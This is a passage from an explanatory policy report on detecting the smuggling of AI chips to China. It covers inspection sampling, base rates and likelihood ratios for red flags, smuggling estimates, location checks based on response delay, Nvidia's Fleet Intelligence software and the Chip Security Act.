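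All the sites should report for the same date. Otherwise, a company can claim that servers missing from one building in March had moved to another by April, and that those missing in April had moved back. Reading the identifiers from the chips also stops a company from counting the same 1,000 servers twice by showing them to inspectors at two sites.

Inspectors may not need to switch on every server. If a company claims to have 5,000 servers but 500 are fakes, an inspector who switches on 50 at random has a 99.5 percent chance of finding at least one fake. If only 50 are fakes, the chance falls to about 40 percent. A small sample is therefore a good way to detect fakes in large numbers, but it can easily miss a few missing servers. The inspector has to choose the sample, because a host with 50 real servers would choose those.

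An honest company could still fail the test. A technician may have replaced a faulty baseboard and sent the old one back, or the company may have lawfully sold some of its servers. Other servers may still be in boxes because the building has no power yet. Investigators could use the missing serial numbers to ask about specific machines, and an honest company should be able to produce repair records, sales contracts or the boxed servers themselves.

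A match in an inspection in December 2026 would show where Megaspeed's chips were at that time, but not where they had been in June 2025 or who was using them remotely. Bringing thousands of smuggled servers back from China for an inspection would be expensive and risky, though. Electricity bills could help show whether the servers were there in the earlier months, since thousands of AI servers use a lot of power and copies use none.

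Nvidia may be able to do some of this checking without a visit. Huang told the Senate that the company had deployed a technology called Fleet Intelligence to help detect smuggling. His written testimony doesn't say how many customers use it, and smugglers would presumably prefer not to use it.

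## How much a flag should change one's mind

A suspicious address should make diversion seem more likely and a clean inspection should make it seem less likely, though neither is conclusive. The size of the change depends on the base rate of diversion and on how often the test flags honest buyers or clears smugglers. Nobody has measured these numbers for AI chips, but invented ones can show how the calculation works and where it tends to go wrong.

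### What one flag is worth

A flag's detection rate is the share of diverted shipments that trigger it, and its false-alarm rate is the share of innocent shipments that trigger it. Together with the base rate, they give the predictive value:

predictive value = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose smugglers divert 200 of 10,000 shipments, or 2 percent. A flag that catches 80 percent of these will pick out 160. If 10 percent of the 9,800 innocent shipments also trigger it, that adds 980 false leads. Only 160 of the 1,140 flagged shipments, or 14 percent, were diverted.

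In this example, a flag raises the chance of diversion from 2 percent to 14, while the chance for a shipment with no flag falls to about 0.5 percent. The flag is therefore useful, but six out of seven flagged buyers are not smugglers. Someone who hears only that the flag catches 80 percent of smugglers may wrongly conclude that a flagged buyer is probably one.

The calculation is easier with odds. Before the flag, the odds of diversion are 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. The flag's likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate, 80 ÷ 10 = 8. Multiplying the odds by 8 gives 8 to 49, a probability of 14 percent, as before.

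### Adding a second test

Investigators could then run a second test on all 1,140 flagged shipments. If it catches 90 percent of diverted shipments and wrongly flags 2 percent of innocent ones, it would flag 144 of the 160 diverted shipments and about 20 of the 980 innocent ones, so 88 percent of the shipments flagged by both tests would have been diverted. The second test would wrongly clear the other 16 diverted shipments.

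The table shows how much the answer depends on the base rate, with the same two invented tests.

| Base rate | Chance of diversion after the flag | After failing both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 26% |
| 2% | 14% | 88% |
| 10% | 47% | 98% |
| 30% | 77% | 99% |

The 88 percent figure assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that a flagged innocent shipment is no more likely to fail the second test than an unflagged one. This often isn't true when both tests use the same source. Suppose a company database wrongly lists a Chinese parent for some honest buyers, causing half of the 980 false leads. If the second test looks up ownership in the same database, it will repeat those 490 mistakes and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 490 innocent shipments. Of the 644 shipments that fail both tests, 144 would then be real diversions, or 22 percent instead of 88. Even if the database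 caused only a tenth of the false leads, the figure would be about 55 percent.

A shared source can also make reassuring evidence look stronger than it is. If a seller, an auditor and a bank all accept the same forged lease, their three approvals are no stronger evidence than one.

### Correcting for inspectors' mistakes

Inspectors miss some violations and wrongly suspect some honest buyers, so the share of unfavorable ratings isn't the true rate of violations even among the buyers they visit. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how many people have a disease. They often use the Rogan-Gladen correction:

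true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is another name for the detection rate. Specificity is the share of innocent buyers that pass, or 1 minus the false-alarm rate.

Of the 582 completed Russia and Belarus checks that the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General audited, 38 were unfavorable, an observed rate of 6.5 percent. Suppose specificity is 0.98, so inspectors wrongly give 2 percent of honest buyers an unfavorable rating. If sensitivity is 0.7, the true rate is (0.065 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.7 + 0.98 − 1), or about 7 percent. If sensitivity is only 0.3, the true rate is about 16 percent.

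The 7 percent is so close to the observed rate because inspectors would have missed about 12 violators and wrongly accused about 11 honest buyers, and these mistakes almost cancel out. With a sensitivity of 0.3, they would have missed about 66 violators, so roughly one in eight favorable ratings would have gone to violators.

Small changes in specificity also change the estimate a lot. With a specificity of 0.95 and a sensitivity of 0.7, the true rate would be about 2 percent. With a specificity of 0.93, the formula gives a negative rate, which is impossible, so inspectors probably make fewer false accusations than that specificity implies.

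The correction assumes the same error rates for every buyer, which is doubtful because careful smugglers are harder to catch. It leaves out the 94 unverified checks and covers only the buyers BIS chose to visit. It also does not account for chance, and if the 582 checks are treated as random draws, the 16 percent figure could easily be anywhere from 9 to 23 percent.

Both 0.7 and 0.3 are guesses until someone measures the inspectors' sensitivity. BIS could do this by having a second team carry out more thorough inspections of a random sample of buyers who passed.

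### How many chips do smugglers take?

Researchers have tried to estimate the number of smuggled chips, which would help establish the base rate. The best-known estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Its median estimate for 2024 is about 140,000 chips, but the true number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

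The model covers two smuggling routes and repeats a calculation many times with different plausible values for each unknown. On the first route, many small sellers in China get chips through shell companies. Reporters had found about 70 sellers advertising restricted chips online and had verified 25 of them, so the model uses a range of 38 to 150 sellers, each selling between 17 and 1,000 chips a month on average. Middle values of about 75 sellers and 130 chips a month give 117,000 chips a year. The low ends give under 8,000 a year and the high ends 1.8 million, which helps explain why the final range is so wide.

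The other route uses real cloud companies in South and Southeast Asia as fronts. In the model, one to ten of these companies each buy 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and divert 40 to 99 percent of them. Grunewald and Fist gave a 75 percent chance that only the small sellers mattered in 2024, a 20 percent chance that both routes did, and about a 5 percent chance that the framework was wrong.

Online advertisements can overstate the supply of chips, though, because some sellers may have had nothing to sell and several may have advertised the same stock. The wide range of sellers partly allows for this. Grunewald and Fist also mistakenly treat Singapore's large share of Nvidia's billing as a sign of smuggling, but the model doesn't use that share.

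Epoch AI later estimated 169,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 280,000 for 2025. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 216,000 for 2025. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview about chip tracking, cites an estimate of over 450,000 for the two years together. These numbers are fairly close, but they aren't independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI took its range for the number of sellers in 2024 from CNAS.

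Epoch AI made a second estimate from alleged diversions, which it scaled up to account for undetected cases. It assumed that 10 to 80 percent of diversion is detected, though a note to the same report gives 10 to 60 percent. The alleged cases total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, a unit that counts a faster chip as more than one H100. The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases make up almost nine-tenths of that total.

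Epoch AI's alleged total includes 50,000 chips for Megaspeed, the difference between the 136,000 the company reportedly imported and the 86,000 Nvidia cataloged. If the missing chips were all in warehouses, as Nvidia maintains, the total would fall to about 171,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's simulations allow for this possibility. But anyone who uses the total to set a base rate and then judges Megaspeed by that rate is counting the suspicion about Megaspeed twice.

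Turning any of these estimates into a base rate also requires the total number of chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled through 2025 is roughly 3 percent of the world's stock, and its 90 percent range works out to between 1 and 7 percent. The world's stock includes chips that never left the United States, so the rate among exports to Southeast Asia is probably higher.

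The rate can also change quickly. CNAS (2023) guessed in October that smugglers would get hundreds of chips into China that year, or perhaps a few thousand. If that guess and the figure of 140,000 for 2024 are both about right, smuggling grew more than tenfold in a year. A flag that was nearly always wrong in early 2023 could have been right quite often by late 2024, even if honest buyers triggered it just as often as before.

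### Chips, shipments and buyers

These estimates count chips, while BIS specialists pick shipments and inspectors visit buyers. The base rate can be very different for each.

Suppose 100 buyers receive 1,000 shipments containing 100,000 chips. Five of the buyers are smugglers, and they divert 20 large shipments containing 30,000 chips in total. The base rate is 5 percent of buyers, 2 percent of shipments and 30 percent of chips. With a likelihood ratio of 8, a flagged shipment would actually be diverted 14 percent of the time. An analyst who used the rate for chips by mistake would calculate 77 percent.

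The gap may be large because smuggling cases vary in size. Epoch AI's list includes a college student with six chips and the Super Micro case, with about 80,000. If most smuggled chips go through a few big buyers, a flag on a randomly chosen small reseller will usually be a false lead even though a large share of all chips ends up in China.

Some buyers are also hard to classify because they divert only part of their orders. A cloud company that keeps half its chips for real customers and sends the other half to China is a smuggler, but a chip picked at random from its orders has only a 50% chance of having gone there. Anyone publishing a rate should therefore state its unit, such as buyers or chips, and explain how they treat partial diversion.

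### Choosing a follow-up test

A useful follow-up test moves the odds a lot, but a pass can move them much more or much less than a fail. Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections, random return requests and response-delay checks as highly effective, though these ratings are judgments, not measured error rates. The table adds Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia's monitoring software.

| Test | Why an honest buyer might fail | How a smuggler might pass |
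|---|---|---|
| Serial-number inspection | Chips under repair or at another site | Copied labels, or chips sent to China after the visit |
| Random return request | Late courier, failed chip | Bringing the chip back in time |
| Response-delay check | Chip switched off, slow network | Taking control of a server used for the check |
| Fleet Intelligence | Software not yet installed, chip in storage | Buying through a company that doesn't have to use it |

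If a flagged shipment has a 14 percent chance of diversion, and an inspection independent of the flag has the lower sensitivity of 0.3 and a specificity of 0.98, an unfavorable rating would raise that chance to 71 percent, while a favorable one would lower it only to 10 percent. With a sensitivity of 0.7, the figures would be 85 and 5 percent. An unfavorable rating is therefore strong evidence of diversion at either sensitivity, but a favorable one is much weaker evidence against it if inspectors are easy to fool.

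Smugglers can also fool inspectors without copying serial numbers. In a case that Grunewald and Fist take from the news outlet The Information, a broker arranged a $120 million order of about 2,400 H100s for a Chinese company. He rented space in a Malaysian data center and kept the chips there for some weeks in case Nvidia's staff came to look, then sent them to China. An inspector who came during those weeks would have found working chips with genuine serial numbers, so only a later visit could have caught him.

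Random return requests would be harder to prepare for. BIS would choose a chip by its serial number and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby US embassy or other US office. Removing a chip is routine. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 chips where operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year because of faults. But BIS would first need a registry of who owns which chip, and embassy staff would have to recognize a copy or a chip with someone else's serial number.

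If a buyer has secretly sold half its chips and BIS asks for five at random, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one is gone. But honest buyers sometimes miss deadlines too. If they miss 2 percent of them, an honest buyer has about a 10 percent chance of missing at least one of five. Two or more misses are much stronger evidence of smuggling, since the smuggler has an 81 percent chance of missing that many and the honest buyer only 0.4 percent. This assumes that the honest buyer's delays are unrelated, but a customs strike could hold up all five chips at once.

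A smuggler might also manage to fly one chip back from Shenzhen in two days. The smuggler would first have to persuade the new owner to take it out of a working server, which gets harder with every request.

### Locating a chip by its response time

A response-delay check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip proves its identity with a secret key stored inside it. The time until the reply arrives sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

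maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip within 5 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 1,000 kilometers, so the chip is at most 500 kilometers away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds by fiber, and at least 17 even at the speed of light in a vacuum.

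A fast reply is therefore very good evidence that a chip isn't in China, but a slow one proves much less, because a chip in Malaysia may have a poor connection or its messages may take a roundabout route. Suppose 90 percent of honest chips reply fast enough, and 1 percent of smuggled chips manage to cheat. A pass would lower a 14 percent chance of diversion to about 0.2 percent, while a fail would raise it to 62 percent. A pass is thus much stronger evidence here than in an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using delay checks as a continuous first screen and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. If a chip that failed the delay check then failed the less sensitive inspection too, and the tests were independent, the chance of diversion would be 96 percent.

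Smugglers could cheat by taking control of a landmark server and falsifying the times. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that private fiber lines could make a chip look closer than it is. A private line can be faster than ordinary internet traffic but not faster than light, so this works only if the checker bases the time limit on normal internet delays. The check is also weaker near a border. Hanoi is less than 200 kilometers from China, so a landmark server there could rule China out only if the chip replied very quickly.

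The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to tell one data center in Johor from its neighbor. Researchers have built a rudimentary version for the H100, but the 20-mile figure is not an error rate, and nobody seems to have published how often such a check wrongly flags honest owners or clears smugglers.

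The cost would be small for a company of Nvidia's size. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The bigger limitation is that a chip can't respond until somebody installs it and connects it to a network. Chips in a warehouse wouldn't respond whether they were in Malaysia or Shenzhen, so the check couldn't have settled the dispute over Megaspeed's stored chips. A chip in Malaysia would also pass the check even if a Chinese company were renting it remotely.

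### What Fleet Intelligence adds

Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 to let customers monitor their chips in different data centers. At the time, it would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). On 30 November 2026, three days before its chief executive testified in the Senate, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) to use the software. Nvidia now says more confidently that the tool is meant "to help combat the complex issue of possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

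The software combines response delays with data from the servers and covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Megaspeed alone reportedly imported more chips than that. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the tool will verify chips' identity and location for BIS audits, so Nvidia won't be the only one to see the results. Nvidia has not said when the requirement begins.

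Refusing to run the software will be more suspicious once every neocloud has to run it. While it was optional, an honest company might have skipped it to save trouble or protect its privacy, so not using it was hardly evidence of smuggling. But a front that poses as, say, a drug company might not count as a neocloud, so the requirement might not cover it. Jensen Huang told the Senate that "no company alone can stop smuggling", which is true, but Nvidia could require more customers to run the software.

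### The Chip Security Act

Congress may require some form of location check. The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require exported AI chips to have security mechanisms that can detect illegal diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the bill 42–0 in March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from the Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga, the bill's sponsor.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act hope to attach it to the annual defense bill. By October 2026, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defense bill, according to Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. In mid-November, the act was one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's version, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).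 It was not yet law, and Congress was expected to release the defense bill's final text in December.

The industry disagrees about whether the bill is practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's own staff told him in technical discussions that of course they could do it, though they never put this in writing. A few weeks later, Nvidia decided to require Fleet Intelligence, which suggests that Foster is right about the basic technology. But tracking cooperative customers is easier than catching cheaters, so the association may still have a point about reliability.

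Passing the act wouldn't guarantee delay checks, because the bill also accepts on-site audits and company statements, and the Commerce Department would choose. In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), a self-described non-expert, points out that the committee's version asks only for "periodic" audits, which a smuggler could prepare for. If Commerce chose scheduled audits, the law could produce many more favorable results without making them much more reliable. The department would also have up to a year after the act became law to impose any requirement, up from six months in the bill's May 2025 version.

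### When smugglers learn the signs

Smugglers can read BIS's published red flags as easily as sellers can. Setting up a shell company costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days, according to Grunewald and Fist. The broker in the Malaysian case also gave his client's shell company a website and email address.

In the earlier example, suppose the flag is a missing website. Once smugglers start building websites, the flag might catch only 30 percent of diverted shipments instead of 80, while 10 percent of honest buyers still trigger it. Of 1,040 flagged shipments, 60 would be diversions, so the flag's predictive value would fall from 14 percent to 6. If only 5 percent of smugglers lacked a website, half the rate among honest buyers, a missing website would be evidence that a buyer was honest.

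A flag's past results can be a poor guide to how useful it is now, especially if they come from prosecutions of people who didn't bother to hide. Signs that are expensive to fake, such as a data center's power supply, should stay useful for longer.

Smugglers can also adapt to reporting thresholds. Grunewald and Fist propose that owners report to BIS whenever more than 100 controlled chips change hands or location abroad within three months. This would give BIS much better records, but a smuggler could spread an order over several shell companies and keep each below 100 chips. BIS could look for groups of such companies with the same address or bank account, though this would produce more false leads.

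Smugglers may also combine several tricks. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, from another Washington think tank, argues that this is partly why evasion is probably more common than people suspect. A false label might fool customs while a real data center fools the seller, and neither would notice the trick that fooled the other.

Insiders are harder to plan around, since a smuggler can't know which employee will talk. Grunewald and Fist want Congress to pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of any resulting penalty, and they suggest limiting rewards to violations worth at least $1 million. Large rewards would probably attract bad tips as well as good ones. The limit would keep out trivial reports but not mistaken ones about large orders.

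### The cost of each kind of mistake

Even a perfectly accurate probability doesn't settle what to do about a flag, because a false lead and a missed smuggler do different kinds of harm. Ignoring other costs, acting makes sense when:

chance of diversion > harm to an innocent buyer ÷ (harm to an innocent buyer + harm of leaving a smuggler alone)

Suppose leaving a smuggler alone does 100 units of harm and visiting an innocent buyer does 1. A visit is then worthwhile if the chance of diversion is above about 1 percent. If visits catch only 30 percent of smugglers, the threshold rises to about 3 percent. Blocking sales to an innocent buyer might do 50 units of harm, which would put the threshold for a ban at 33 percent. A flag that is right 14 percent of the time would then justify a visit but not a ban.

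BIS has limited staff, and visiting all 1,140 flagged buyers in the example would require more than 60 percent as many checks as it carried out for goods of every kind in fiscal 2025. Running a cheap remote test first could cut the visits to about 164, but would miss 16 of the 160 diverted shipments. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how inspectors would use the time saved.

The harms are hard to compare. An innocent company can lose customers, investors and months of work, as WuXi Biologics did, and it may never recover some of those losses. But BIS can remove a company from a list, while it has little hope of recovering servers from a data center in China. Delay also helps the smuggler, because AI chips are most valuable when they are new.

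The size of the order should matter as well. A 14 percent chance that eight chips have gone missing may not be worth an officer's trip to Malaysia, but the same chance for 8,000 chips certainly is. A chip company loses money when BIS blocks an innocent customer, while officials get the blame when a military laboratory in China turns out to have the chips, so companies and officials could agree on every probability and still disagree about the threshold for acting.
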